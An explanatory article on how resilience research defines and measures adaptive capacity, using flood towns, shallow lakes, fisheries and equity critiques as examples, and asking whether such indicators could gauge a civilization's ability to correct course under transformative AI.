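# Adaptive capacity indicators: how resilience research measures the ability to learn and adapt, and whether the measures apply to civilization under transformative AI

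## What adaptive capacity is and why it is hard to measure

Adaptive capacity is the latent ability of people or institutions to prepare for change, adjust to it and learn from it. In research on environmental change, ecologists, geographers and climate scientists apply the term to households, fishing villages, cities and countries that face drought, floods or rising seas. Planners use assessments of adaptive capacity to decide what to change and where. The term nearly always appears with two others, resilience and vulnerability. Resilience is the ability of a system to absorb disturbance and reorganize while keeping essentially the same function and structure. Vulnerability is the propensity to be harmed.

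### A town on a flood plain

A hypothetical town of 5,000 people sits beside a river that floods about once a decade. The school, the clinic and 800 houses stand on low ground. These buildings and the people in them are the town's exposure, meaning whatever is located where the water could harm it. Sensitivity is how much harm a given flood does to what is exposed. A metre of water ruins a timber house with wiring near the floor but barely damages a house on concrete piers, though both are equally exposed.

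Coping capacity is the ability to respond to a shock and recover from it in the short term with the means already at hand. For a town facing a flood, those means might include pumps, a few boats, a volunteer fire brigade, some families' savings, and relatives who live uphill. *Annex II* (2022), the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses a slightly longer period, "the short to medium term".

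In a town that floods, adaptive capacity concerns what people can change between floods. It includes the council's ability to forbid new building on low ground, find the money to move the school, and persuade landowners to agree. It also includes whether anyone records which streets flooded first and whether next year's plan changes as a result. The IPCC defines it broadly, as the ability to adjust to potential damage, take advantage of opportunities or respond to consequences, and sets no time limit.

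A town can be good at coping with floods but poor at adapting to them, or the reverse. A town with excellent volunteers may pump out the same basements for fifty years, while a poorer town with no boats moves uphill after the second flood. Skilful coping may even weaken the case for moving, because it reduces the harm from each flood. Counting pumps and boats helps an assessor judge a town's ability to cope, but may reveal very little about its ability to learn.

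### Where the idea came from

The vocabulary of resilience goes back to Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). Holling, an ecologist, thought that his colleagues had taken from physics a habit of studying systems close to equilibrium. That approach works for a machine that should perform steadily under predictable conditions, but it suits lakes and forests badly, because unexpected outside events keep disturbing them and it matters more whether they will persist at all.

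Holling plots the sizes of two interacting populations, such as a predator and its prey, as a point on a plane and follows the point over time. From some starting points the populations spiral in towards a steady balance, while from others the swings grow until one population dies out. The region from which the system returns to balance is a domain of attraction, and a system can have several. Holling used this picture to separate two properties that ecologists had treated as one. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it swings. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still persist, so it depends on where the edge of the domain lies.

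The spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on balsam fir in eastern Canada, shows how much stability and resilience can differ. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was extremely rare in between. Each outbreak killed most of the mature fir and spared the spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise have crowded out. According to Holling, these enormous swings in the insect's numbers keep the forest going, so the system has very high resilience despite very low stability.

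The lake trout of Lake Michigan are the more discouraging case for measuring resilience. The yearly catch fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940, rose noticeably for four years, and then collapsed. By the 1950s the fish were near extinction. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built and was still scarce at the time. Holling thought the underlying cause was decades of fishing, which had worn down the population's ability to take a further blow, so that something else would have set off the collapse if the lamprey had not. Yet for a long period "there were no obvious signs of problems". An assessor in 1940, looking at four decades of healthy catches, would have rated the fishery highly.

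Holling proposed ways to measure resilience. If the domain of attraction is a bowl with a notch in its rim, one measure is the area within which the system can be disturbed and still return. Another is the height of the notch above the bottom of the bowl, which corresponds to how much the forces on the system must change before every path leads to extinction. Both require knowing the bowl's shape, and Holling conceded that researchers would seldom have enough information to determine it.

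The fallback was statistical. In a model with random events, two other ecologists had found that the sizes of surviving populations roughly follow a standard distribution, the negative binomial. For that distribution the mean *m* and the variance *v* (where *v* is larger than *m*) fix the probability of a population of zero:

P(0) = (*m*/*v*)^(*m*²/(*v* − *m*))

With a mean of 20 and a variance of 100, the probability of extinction is about 3 in 10,000. Doubling the variance raises it to about 6 in 1,000. An ecologist can therefore estimate this risk without observing an extinction. But the method requires sampling many comparable populations, and it is less useful for systems that are larger and more nearly unique.

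From the late 1980s researchers carried resilience over to social-ecological systems, in which they study people, their institutions and the natural resources they depend on as one system. The definition that many of them now use comes from Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*. They described resilience as the capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganize while keeping "essentially the same function, structure, identity, and feedbacks", and divided it into four aspects:

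- latitude, or how far a system can change before it loses the ability to recover;
- resistance, or how hard it is to change;
- precariousness, or how close it already is to a threshold;
- panarchy, or the influence of larger and smaller systems, as when a national government or a world market upsets a village.

When resilience research began to include people, it also had to account for their intentions, which led to two more terms. Adaptability is the actors' capacity to influence resilience, and transformability is their capacity to build a fundamentally new system when the old one becomes untenable.

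Walker and colleagues point out a problem for measurement: a threshold can move while the system stays where it is, so a town or a lake may end up on the wrong side of it without any change in its own condition. They also held that the concepts are "by their nature" rather imprecise, much like justice or wellbeing, and that very narrow definitions can do harm. That view is sensible for a theorist but less helpful to someone who has to measure a particular town.

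Janssen, Schoon and colleagues (2006), in *Scholarly networks on resilience, vulnerability and adaptation*, traced citations and co-authorships among 2,286 publications from 1967 to 2005. Resilience research came out of ecology and mathematics and relied on theoretical models, while vulnerability research came out of geography and the study of natural hazards and mostly compared case studies. Work on adaptation had older roots in anthropology and had turned to climate change by the 1990s. Of the 650 papers on adaptation, 258 (about 40%) also dealt with vulnerability, compared with only 95 of the 1,084 papers on resilience (about 9%). Janssen and colleagues nevertheless saw signs that the fields were becoming more connected.

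The vulnerability tradition treats adaptive capacity as one component of vulnerability. Adger (2006) identified the key parameters in all formulations of vulnerability as the stress to which a system is exposed, its sensitivity and its adaptive capacity. The 2022 IPCC glossary includes sensitivity and a lack of capacity to cope and adapt in vulnerability, but treats exposure separately. Risk arises when a hazard meets both exposure and vulnerability. Moving a flood-prone town's school uphill would therefore make the town less vulnerable under Adger's scheme, while under the IPCC's it would reduce the town's exposure but not its vulnerability.

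Vulnerability research and resilience research both need the concept of adaptive capacity, and *Adaptive capacity and its assessment* (Engle, 2011) proposed using it to connect the two traditions. *Adaptive capacity beyond the household* (Vallury, Smith and colleagues, 2022) later reviewed 287 empirical studies, and its citation analysis suggested that whether researchers choose a vulnerability or a community resilience framework may still influence which indicators and methods they use.

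### Why assessors have to measure it indirectly

Whitney, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive capacity*, call adaptive capacity a "latent ability", and it is hard to measure mostly because it is latent. During a decade without floods, a town that could rezone its low-lying land looks much like one that never will. The difference shows under stress, when it is too late for an assessment to help.

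Engle suggested getting around this by studying the governance, institutions and management that helped places through recent climatic events. Such evidence usefully shows how people really behaved, but only during a particular event, such as one flood, and under the people in office at the time. If the mayor retires or the engineer who remembered the last flood moves away, the place may become less able to adapt, but its record of success stays the same. A place that has not yet faced the stress in question has no such record.

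So most large assessments rely on indicators, which are observable quantities that stand in for something nobody can observe directly. For the flood town, these might be household savings, years of schooling, hospital beds per thousand people and the existence of a written flood plan. The assessor then usually combines them into a single score, called a composite index. A common method rescales each indicator to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting the lowest value found in any town and dividing by the range. The score is the weighted sum of the rescaled indicators.

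The weights given to indicators can decide how places rank. Suppose town A scores 0.9 on savings and 0.3 on public participation in planning, while town B scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, A leads by 0.60 to 0.55. If participation counts double, B leads by 0.60 to 0.50. The ranking changes even though the towns have not, and neither weighting has been tested against an actual flood. The IPCC acknowledges that a vulnerability index typically combines several indicators "assumed to represent vulnerability".

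Whitney and colleagues compared eleven approaches to assessing adaptive capacity in coastal communities, including national indicators, household surveys, behavioural experiments and oral histories. They concluded that each approach produces different results and recommendations, and that the choice of method can lead to different interventions. Large-scale social indicators help policymakers compare regions, but they are generic, give only relative scores and leave little room for local knowledge. Interviews within one community provide more depth, but their findings may not apply to neighbouring communities.

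Another problem is that researchers often measure a community's capacity by adding up data on its households. "Community" was the most common level of analysis in the studies that Vallury and colleagues reviewed, used in 76 of the 287. The reviewers argue that adding up households ignores the interactions through which people make decisions together. In the flood town, 2,000 families could be well insured while the council still can't pass a zoning rule, possibly because those same families vote against it.

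Whether a score means what its makers hope is a question of validity, which comes in several kinds.

Content validity is the degree to which the indicators cover the whole concept. An index that scored the flood town only on savings and hospital beds would lack it, because neither measures whether the council can change the building rules.

Construct validity is the degree to which the score behaves as the underlying concept should, correlating with measures of related concepts and staying distinct from measures of others. If the town's score simply tracked average income, the assessor would have measured wealth instead of adaptive capacity.

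Criterion validity is the degree to which a score agrees with an independently observed outcome, such as losses or recovery after a disaster. If the score is valid in this sense, towns that scored high before a flood should lose less, or recover better, than towns that scored low and had equally severe flooding.

Criterion validity is the hardest to establish, and it deserves the most weight because an index can look complete and behave sensibly while predicting nothing. Losses depend on the size of the flood and on outside aid as well as on what the town did, so an assessor needs many towns and a way to control for those factors. The assessor must also choose which outcome the index should predict. Speed of recovery is the natural candidate, but it is close to what Holling called stability, and Walker and colleagues said explicitly that it cannot serve as the measure of resilience. A town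 that rebuilds the same timber houses on the same low ground within three months has recovered quickly without learning anything. An index that predicts this kind of recovery is probably measuring coping capacity rather than adaptive capacity.

In 2015, after a decade of growing international interest in adaptation, Williams, Fenton and Huq wrote in *Knowledge and adaptive capacity* that adaptive capacity "remains difficult to bound and measure".

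### From a flood town to a civilization

We can ask the same question about a civilization that the assessor asks about the town. A civilization's correctability is its ability to notice that it is on a wrong course and change course in time. The question becomes pressing with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Changes that large create many opportunities for serious mistakes, some of which might be hard to undo, so it would be valuable to know beforehand whether the institutions that should catch them work.

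Resilience research is a reasonable place to look for measures of adaptive capacity. Its practitioners have spent half a century studying systems that face unforeseen shocks, and have tried their measures on villages and whole countries. They also have an answer to the objection that nobody can predict what transformative AI will do. Holling argued that managing for resilience "does not require a precise capacity to predict the future", only the ability to devise systems that can absorb unexpected events, whatever form they take. If that holds for fisheries and flood plains, perhaps an assessor could score a civilization's readiness without first predicting how AI will develop.

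There are reasons to doubt that these indicators apply to civilization. Walker and colleagues note that resilience "is not always a good thing", and a civilization may be very good at staying on a wrong course. Researchers can compare the scores of a hundred towns with how each town later fared in a flood, but there is only one civilization, and it has not been through transformative AI before. A calm record would be weak reassurance, as it was with the trout. The case for borrowing the indicators therefore depends on how well they have predicted outcomes where their predictions can be checked, and on whether the qualities they measure in a town or a country are the ones that let a civilization change course in time.

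## Deciding whether a system should persist, adapt or transform

Before an assessor scores anything, someone has to say what should survive, and what it should survive. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, call this the question of "resilience of what to what". One of their cases, the sheep country of western New South Wales in Australia, shows how the answer can change the score. Heavy grazing and an end to regular burning let woody shrubs crowd out the grass that sheep need. Wool production fell, and low wool prices forced many graziers off the land. But during the 1990s goats, which also eat shrubs, went from being almost worthless to being worth more than sheep, so some farms switched. An assessor would have scored the region badly on the resilience of wool growing, but might have scored it quite well on the resilience of livestock farming of any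 kind.

The answer also has to specify a period and an area. Iron axes probably helped early farming societies last by letting people clear more forest and grow more food. But people eventually cleared so much that leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil. Similarly, a region may look resilient only because state aid gets it through droughts. If many regions rely on such aid, the state itself may be in trouble.

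### A lake that can be clear or turbid

The textbook example of a system with more than one lasting state is a shallow lake. Scheffer (2001) describes how each state maintains itself in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*. In a clear lake, water plants hold down the mud and take up nutrients, which keeps the water clear enough for plants to grow. In a turbid lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow, so waves and feeding fish stir up the bare mud. The tiny animals that graze on algae also have nowhere to hide, so fish eat them and the algae bloom. Each state has its own basin of attraction, which Holling called a domain, and a threshold separates the two.

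Suppose a clear lake normally holds 20 micrograms of phosphorus per litre and turns turbid above a threshold of 60 (the numbers are invented). A storm that washes in another 30 does no lasting damage. Over the next thirty years, phosphorus from fertilizer and manure builds up in the surrounding soil and in the mud of the lake bed. The lake now normally holds only 25 micrograms, but the threshold has fallen to 40, so the same storm turns it turbid.

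This lake has all four aspects of resilience that Walker and colleagues distinguished. Its latitude, the distance from the normal level to the threshold, is at first 40 micrograms. Its precariousness depends on how close it is to the threshold today. If a wet spring has already raised the level to 50, only 10 micrograms remain. Its resistance is how much runoff it takes to raise the level, so a large lake has more than a pond. Panarchy includes the farm subsidies that affect how much fertilizer farmers put on their fields. Walker and colleagues advised against measuring the aspects separately, because they depend on one another, but thought assessors could make useful qualitative judgements about each.

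Clear water can be hard to restore once a shallow lake has turned turbid. In the lake model used in *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States*, a clear lake turns turbid at a high nutrient load and clears again only at a far lower one. Reversing the most recent increase in pollution would therefore not bring back the submerged plants.

Holling had warned that researchers would seldom know the shape of a basin, and this is true of lakes. Carpenter and colleagues suggest measuring phosphorus in the surrounding soil instead, which many agencies already do. Soil phosphorus changes slowly, and as it rises it shrinks the clear-water basin and makes large pulses of pollution more likely. It is a better indicator than water clarity, which may look fine until the lake flips. Yet *Operationalization and Measurement of Social-Ecological Resilience* (2019) covered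 50 attempts to measure resilience, and only 20% of them dealt with slow variables or feedbacks.

The thresholds themselves are in dispute. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, compared nutrients and algae in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. Averaging several years of data for each lake reduces noise, so it should leave two clusters if lakes have two states, or bring the lakes closer to a single line if algae simply increase with nutrients. They found a single line, and in the 99 lakes with five years of data, nutrients explained about 84% of the variation in the five-year averages, compared with 71% in single years. The result seriously weakens the textbook example, though it leaves open whether phosphorus from the mud creates a threshold in deeper lakes.

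Statistical warning signs have a mixed record too. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) examines nine lakes with long monitoring records. Many of the accepted regime shifts in those lakes were not critical transitions, the kind that such warnings are meant to detect, and most of the warnings performed poorly. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) describes two cases in which warning signs did appear. One lake's sediments record years of flickering between clear and turbid before the final change. In a Wisconsin experiment, ecologists gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish and saw wider fluctuations as the lake approached its shift. An assessor should therefore have evidence that a particular lake has a threshold before reporting how close the lake is to it.

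### A harmful state that lasted

Carpenter and colleagues point out that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient. Their most detailed example is Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where people spent decades trying to get the lake out of a state they disliked.

Settlers began ploughing the surrounding prairie around 1840, and the lake slowly grew richer in nutrients. After the Second World War farming intensified, the city spread, and water quality collapsed. A decade of public debate led to a plan to divert sewage from the lake. Engineers finished the work in 1971, but the water hardly improved, because runoff from farms and suburbs had replaced the phosphorus from the sewage. Managers then tried to reduce runoff from the steepest part of the catchment, but farmers had little motivation to take part.

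In the 1980s managers stocked the lake with walleye and pike. These fish eat smaller fish, which eat the animals that graze on algae, so adding more of them should make the water clearer. The plan worked for a few years. Then anglers caught many of the stocked fish, and the rains of 1993 washed in the largest load of phosphorus ever measured there. In 1998 managers began a new plan to halve the pollution from runoff.

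An assessor who looked at the new sewage scheme in 1971 would probably have predicted a recovery. A prediction based on soil phosphorus would have been gloomier and more accurate, but researchers did not clearly see that soil phosphorus was rising until decades after they first described the widespread damage to lakes.

Measures of learning might have misled the assessor even more. The people around Lake Mendota would have done well on many checklists of adaptive capacity, because they argued about the problem in public, drew on university scientists and changed their approach after each failure. Yet they knew about the problem for half a century without correcting it, largely because farmers profited from the farming that polluted the lake while other people bore much of the harm. A civilization could likewise be good at noticing its mistakes but still fail to correct them.

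### Adapting or becoming something else

Adaptability includes escaping from a bad state as well as staying in a good one. Managers of a turbid lake could bind the phosphate chemically, which might shift the lake to its clear state but would leave the thresholds where they were. Farmers could also change their practices until soil phosphorus fell, which would shrink the turbid state's basin of attraction. Either way, the system would still be a farming district with a lake, whereas transformation changes what the system consists of, usually including how people earn a living. Walker and colleagues admit that the line between adaptation and transformation can be fuzzy.

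Their clearest case of transformation comes from south-eastern Zimbabwe. After many decades of cattle ranching, the land had become worse for livestock and the terms of trade had declined. A severe drought in the early 1980s then triggered a shift from many separate cattle ranches to a few wildlife conservancies. The owners removed all the livestock and fences and ran the land collectively for tourism and hunting.

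In 1979, an assessor could have correctly concluded from grass, cattle and ranch income that ranching was in trouble, but not whether the ranchers would go bankrupt, keep ranching or take down their fences. To judge that, the assessor would have had to ask whether enough wildlife remained to attract visitors, and whether neighbours who had always ranched separately would pool their land. Even good answers might not have been enough. Walker and colleagues also cite Zimbabwe as a place where an autocratic national government later reversed a region's transformation, a danger that a survey of ranchers would probably have missed. The case was also selected after it had succeeded, and was not compared with ranching districts that faced the same drought and did not transform.

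In 2006 Walker and others proposed some general determinants of transformability: incentives to change, awareness of what is happening at other scales, willingness to experiment, and the reserves and governance to carry the change through. MathisonSlee, Lade and colleagues (2022), in *Fourteen propositions for resilience, fourteen years later*, reviewed 627 publications that cite the 2006 paper. Only 24 referred to this proposal, and most of those applied it to a particular case, such as managing a river basin. The review therefore gives little support for using these determinants as a checklist.

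### Why strength in one respect can be weakness in another

Building adaptability can reduce transformability. Each successful adjustment makes the present way of life more viable and gives people more reason to invest in it. Walker and colleagues expected a tension between the two but thought some attributes, such as diverse forms of capital, would help with both.

Salgueiro-Otero, Barnes and Ojea (2022) provide some evidence of the tension in *Climate adaptation pathways and the role of social-ecological networks in small-scale fisheries*. They asked 404 fishers in Galicia, Spain, what they would do if their fishing income fell permanently by 15%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. About half said they would carry on unchanged after a 15% loss, and about 62% said they would leave fishing after a 90% loss. As losses grew, most moved at some point from carrying on, to changing their gear or catch, to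 combining fishing with other work, to leaving, though many skipped steps.

Fishers who talked with members of their own fishing group were more likely to say they would change gear or catch. Those who talked with other groups were more likely to say they would take up a second livelihood or leave, particularly when the losses were large. Fishers who trusted their own group more were more likely to say they would carry on as before. These are stated intentions, and the researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (10%), so the pattern needs confirmation. Even so, it is a problem for any index that treats trust only as a strength.

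People under pressure may also strengthen the wrong ties. *A network perspective of human–nature interactions in dynamic and fast-changing landscapes* describes an island in Papua New Guinea where coral cover fell from 41% to 12% between 2002 and 2018 while the population grew by half. Between 2016 and 2018, the islanders drew closer together and became more inclined to associate with people like themselves. If the Galician pattern holds there, they were getting better at adapting as fishers when the reef's decline might soon force them to do something other than fish.

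Preparing for shocks involves a similar trade-off. Folke and colleagues (2010), in a passage reprinted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, distinguish specified resilience, which protects a particular part of a system from particular shocks, from general resilience, which covers all kinds of shocks, including completely new ones. Improving specified resilience can reduce general resilience, because people concentrate on frequent threats and neglect the alternatives they would need in a rare one. Europe, for example, concentrated on improving air travel and gave less attention to international travel by land and water, so it had too few alternatives when ash from an Icelandic volcano grounded passenger jets in 2010. This example illustrates the argument but does not test it, and many precautions, such as savings, help with both familiar and unfamiliar shocks.

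Carpenter et al. (2012) argue that rare or unprecedented disturbances call for general resilience, which researchers often assess by looking for features such as diversity and modularity. Transformative AI would be a disturbance of this kind. But general resilience is much harder to validate, because an assessor cannot check a score against a shock that nobody has imagined.

### The adaptive cycle and its traps

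Gunderson and Holling's *Panarchy* (2002) adds a theory of when systems are open to change. In the adaptive cycle, a system grows quickly, then enters a long conservation phase in which it becomes more efficient and less flexible as its resources become tied up. A shock eventually causes a collapse, or release, which frees those resources. The system then reorganizes, giving new species, firms or policies their best chance, before growth resumes. A mature forest that burns and regrows is a simple example.

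A system can also get stuck. In a poverty trap, people have too few resources and options to reorganize. About 5% of the Galician fishers said they would carry on unchanged even after losing 90% of their fishing income, which may be a sign of such a trap, or of attachment to fishing as a way of life. In a rigidity trap, a system is so tightly connected and inflexible that new ideas have little effect, even if the system is rich. An index built on income, schooling and strong institutions would detect many poverty traps, but a system in a rigidity trap could score very high on it. Missing rigidity traps matters more for a civilization that AI has made rich and locked into its course.

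The theory of the adaptive cycle is not strong enough to identify which phase a society is in, although knowing the phase would be useful. Carpenter and colleagues call the cycle "a useful metaphor" and say it is not a testable hypothesis. Walker and colleagues allow systems to skip phases or move backwards, so almost any history can fit the cycle. MathisonSlee and colleagues found that researchers in many disciplines use the cycle to describe change but seldom question it. They cite one study in which resilience did not always decline before a collapse, contrary to what the cycle implies, and note that phases are easier to identify afterwards. An assessor can use the cycle to think of questions, but should not include a phase in a score.

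### Two sets of records

An assessor should record different things depending on whether the goal is for the system to persist or transform. The table shows how this might work in a fishing village. The entries on contact and trust follow the Galician survey, and the others are illustrations.

| What the assessor examines | If the village should go on fishing | If it should find another living |
|---|---|---|
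| Fish stock | Distance above the level at which it would collapse | Time left before it can no longer support the village |
| Contact | Communication within each fishing group | Communication between groups |
| Trust within a group | A likely help in staying put | A possible obstacle |
| Money | Funds to repair boats and survive a bad season | Funds for training or a new business |
| Rules | Limits that protect the stock | Freedom to take up other work |
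| Later success | Fishing continues and the stock holds up | People live decently, with or without fishing |

An assessor who is unsure which future the village needs should keep both records and report them separately. A composite index would hide the conflict, since high trust might raise one score and lower the other.

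## Deciding whose resilience is measured

When a fishing village has to choose between staying with fishing and finding other work, the boat owners may want to carry on while the deckhands would rather leave, and a plan that suits one group can harm the other. The question "resilience of what to what" leaves out for whom. Geographers and other social scientists have long objected that assessors who don't ask "for whom" still end up putting some people's interests first, often those of people who were already well off.

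### A flood wall that helps most of a city

A hypothetical city of 100,000 people uses a crude resilience score, the percentage of residents whose homes would stay dry in a once-in-a-century flood. The council builds a wall along the riverbank in Old Town. The river can no longer spread out there, so more water runs on to Millside, the district downstream.

| District | Residents | Dry before the wall | Dry after the wall |
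|---|---|---|---|
| Old Town | 50,000 | 60% | 90% |
| Hillside | 30,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Millside | 20,000 | 60% | 40% |
| Whole city | 100,000 | 69% | 80% |

The number of people in Millside whose homes would flood rises from 8,000 to 12,000, but anyone who saw only the bottom row would call the wall a success because the city's score rises by 11 points.

Even the district figure can hide differences between groups of residents. Suppose that 8,000 people in Millside own homes on slightly higher ground, 12,000 rent on the low ground, and all the extra flooding hits the renters. The share of owners who stay dry remains at 75%, while the share of renters who do falls from 50% to 17%. If Millside were a separate town, the city's score would rise from 71% to 90%, and no breakdown of the city's figures would show the harm to Millside's renters.

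The wall keeps another 15,000 people dry in Old Town but floods another 4,000 in Millside. A council might reasonably accept that trade if it also paid to raise the Millside houses. Separate figures don't settle whether to build the wall, but they let the council see the trade, which the average hides.

Some adaptation projects shift risk onto other people. *Resilience Science Must-Knows* (Norström, Queiroz and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis that draws on a survey of 123 researchers, describes levees that protect one neighbourhood and worsen flooding downstream. It also warns that cities may displace poor residents to build exclusive "climate-friendly" neighbourhoods. These examples don't show how often adaptation moves harm onto others. Some projects reach people at high risk. In Durban, South Africa, several settlements that took part in a river restoration programme suffered less disruption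 in the 2022 floods than settlements that did not, though they may have differed in other ways.

### What the critics object to

Cote and Nightingale (2012) argued that researchers had extended the concept of resilience from ecology to society without paying enough attention to values or to whose knowledge counts. In their view, power and competing values are part of the internal workings of a social-ecological system. In the invented city, a diagram of the river, the wall and the houses would not show why Old Town got the wall. The reason may be that its residents have more influence over the council. Cote and Nightingale also thought resilience research was repeating a fault of older research on hazards, which had focused on physical shocks and neglected the political and economic causes of vulnerability. They still valued the concept of resilience as a way to bring disciplines together.

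MacKinnon and Derickson (2012), in *From Resilience to Resourcefulness*, wanted to replace the concept of resilience. They held that an ecological idea becomes conservative when people apply it to social relations, and that state agencies and experts define resilience from outside. They also considered a town or neighbourhood the wrong scale, because the processes that shape its resilience operate mainly at the scale of capitalism as a whole. They proposed "resourcefulness" instead, which Meerow and Newell (2016), in *Urban resilience for whom, what, when, where, and why?*, describe as giving marginalized communities the capacity to transform society and bring about the futures they want.

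The charge of conservatism applies better to how agencies use resilience than to the theory. Years earlier, Carpenter and colleagues had pointed out that dictatorships can be resilient, and Walker and colleagues had allowed for transformation. The objection about scale is harder to answer. A town might have a good flood plan and still lose its only large employer to a decision made abroad, and an index would then give the residents a lower score for something they could not change. Governments at the UN climate talks have a related dispute over which indicators should track finance.

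In *Why resilience is unappealing to social science*, Olsson, Jerneck and colleagues (2015) make a third critique, that the theory's basic concepts fit poorly with social science, including system boundaries, thresholds, self-organization and function. The standard definition of resilience depends on function, for example, but people may disagree about what a system's function is. In a farming district, a landowner might say it is to produce wheat for export, while a labourer might say it is to provide a living for the people there. If a drought drove out the labourers but left the harvest intact, the district would be resilient given the landowner's view of its function, but would have collapsed given the labourer's. Olsson and colleagues found that ecologists and environmental scientists used resilience theory much more than researchers in five social sciences did. They recommended drawing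 on several theories instead of fitting everything into one.

Resilience can still be measured. Thorén and Olsson (2018), in *Is resilience a normative concept?*, concluded that resilience in the narrow sense, the ability to absorb a disturbance, is a descriptive term. An assessor can therefore measure the resilience of wheat exports without approving of them. The decision to measure wheat exports instead of labourers' livelihoods does involve a value judgement, and the assessor can at least write that decision down.

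### How resilience researchers have replied

In *Global environmental change I*, Brown (2014) reviewed work published mainly since 2010 and found researchers studying community resilience, transformation and even resilience as a basis for radical change. But Brown still found relatively little analysis of how resilience differs between social groups.

Thomas Hahn and Björn Nykvist tested the criticisms against published papers, and Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Who's got the power?* (2017) summarizes their results. Of the 183 papers they read from 2011 and 2012, when the criticism was at its strongest, about a third treated adaptability as something people pursue deliberately, which refutes the claim that the whole field sees adaptation as automatic. About two-thirds used the term in an explicitly or vaguely normative way. Of 798 papers from 2001 to 2015, 198 mentioned "transform" in the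 title, abstract or keywords, but only 44 mentioned "power".

Hahn and Nykvist concluded that their field does not neglect power and conflict. The count gives that conclusion limited support, because 44 out of 798 is under 6%, though a paper can analyse power without using the word in its abstract. They more persuasively advise researchers to avoid words like "desirable" or say by whose standard they apply. People in Millside can then dispute a claim that something is "desirable for Old Town homeowners".

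Later work gives power a more central place. *What is equitable resilience?* (Matin, Forrester and Ensor, 2018) reviews 171 papers and defines equitable resilience as a form that takes account of social vulnerability and of unequal access to power, knowledge and resources. The definition is intended for use alongside existing indicators. Norström and colleagues devote one of their nine main messages for decision-makers to agency (the capacity to make decisions and act on them) and another to power imbalances. They also report that some institutions cite a community's strong agency as a reason not to invest in that community, so a high score can harm the people being measured.

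### Five questions to settle before scoring

Meerow and Newell accept much of the criticism but think the concept is worth keeping. They propose that the people involved agree on what resilience means and what counts as the city, then work through five questions together before mapping or measuring anything. In the city with the flood wall, the questions might go as follows.

- **For whom?** The council may listen to Old Town's homeowners more than to Millside's renters. Someone has to say who sets the goal and whose losses count.
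- **Of what, to what?** A wall protects houses from the river but does nothing for their occupants in a heatwave.
- **When?** A once-in-a-century flood estimated from old records may come more often as the climate changes.
- **Where?** Leaving Millside off the map removes the harm from the score.
- **Why?** A council that wants to reduce the cost of damage would protect expensive houses first. One that wants to keep people from becoming homeless would start with those who have no savings.

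Choosing the time period over which to measure resilience is especially awkward for a whole civilization, because many of the people a mistake would affect have not been born and cannot take part in the decision.

Meerow and Newell show how much the answers matter with two hypothetical plans for new green space in Los Angeles, which they mapped with real data. In one, a city department that wants to manage stormwater favours the census tracts with the most land in flood zones. In the other, a non-profit that wants fairer access to parks favours the tracts with the least accessible parkland per person. The tracts' scores under the two plans were negatively correlated, so a plan based on flooding alone would tend to pass over neighbourhoods that lack parks.

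They then repeated the comparison for the much larger council districts. The correlation was still negative but no longer statistically significant, perhaps partly because there are far fewer districts than tracts. Some of the high-priority areas also disappeared from the map. Even a tract, which has about 4,000 people on average, can look well supplied because of one large park that residents on the far side cannot easily reach.

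One solution they suggest is to combine several criteria and ask a wide range of stakeholders to weight them. That would make the choice visible, but whoever selects the stakeholders would still have considerable influence over the result.

### What coastal assessments measure

Espinoza Córdova, Krause and colleagues (2024), in *Framing adaptive capacity of coastal communities*, examined how researchers make these choices in practice. They searched two databases for English-language, peer-reviewed assessments published from 2014 to 2021 that used indicators, and found 42. They coded each one on seven points:

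- the problem and purpose;
- the theory behind the assessment;
- the level of society it covered;
- the period;
- the attributes it measured;
- the use of the results;
- who took part.

Most of the studies treated adaptive capacity as something that reduces the impact of climate change. Although 88% set out to assess communities, more than 80% relied mainly on data about individuals and households, a problem Vallury and colleagues had noted more widely. Social and economic characteristics such as income and education appeared in 86% of the studies, access to assets in 60%, and governance in about 30%. Only 17% considered links between levels, such as cooperation between a community and its government.

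Only one of the 42 studies distinguished people by age and migration status, and most did not distinguish between demographic groups at all. A similar study of the invented city would probably have reported Millside as a single community and missed the gap between owners and renters.

Residents also had little say in what the studies measured. Stakeholders took part in 29 of them, but in 19 they mainly supplied data. The stakeholders who helped choose the indicators tended to be officials and community leaders. Researchers nearly always defined the problem themselves, and only three studies reported sharing their results with the public or the local community.

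Espinoza Córdova and colleagues argue that this approach can lead to bad advice. If an index counts wealth as adaptive capacity, giving fishers more access to credit looks like a way to increase it. But the review cites research in which credit programmes for small-scale fisheries often benefited the fishing elite and rarely helped poorer fishers. Fishers with more money may also buy larger boats and deplete the stock that everyone depends on. The review did not test whether the framing of the 42 assessments changed what governments did, so its warning about policy is plausible but unproven.

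### Asking people to rate themselves

Outsiders usually decide what counts as resilience and score it, but an assessor can also ask people to rate their own. A surveyor in Millside could ask each household how confident it is, from 1 to 5, that it would be living normally again within six months of a serious flood, and let the household decide what "normally" means.

One reason to ask residents about their own resilience is that Matin and colleagues' definition of equitable resilience starts from people's own perception of their position. Another is that residents know things a census does not record. On the website Rethink, Brown argues that adaptive capacity is much more than assets and infrastructure, and is closely tied to people's belief that they can act effectively, their shared identities and their motivation to change. An outsider who counted only savings and concrete houses would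 give the same score to two families with the same assets, even if one intended to rebuild and the other had given up.

Self-ratings have errors of their own. Old Town's residents may feel safe because the wall has held back every small flood so far. A family with few possessions may expect an easier recovery than a richer family does, even if the richer family would be back in a dry house months earlier. If aid goes to places with low scores, people have a reason to rate themselves low. A 4 in one town may not mean the same as a 4 in another, whereas hospital bed counts are roughly comparable.

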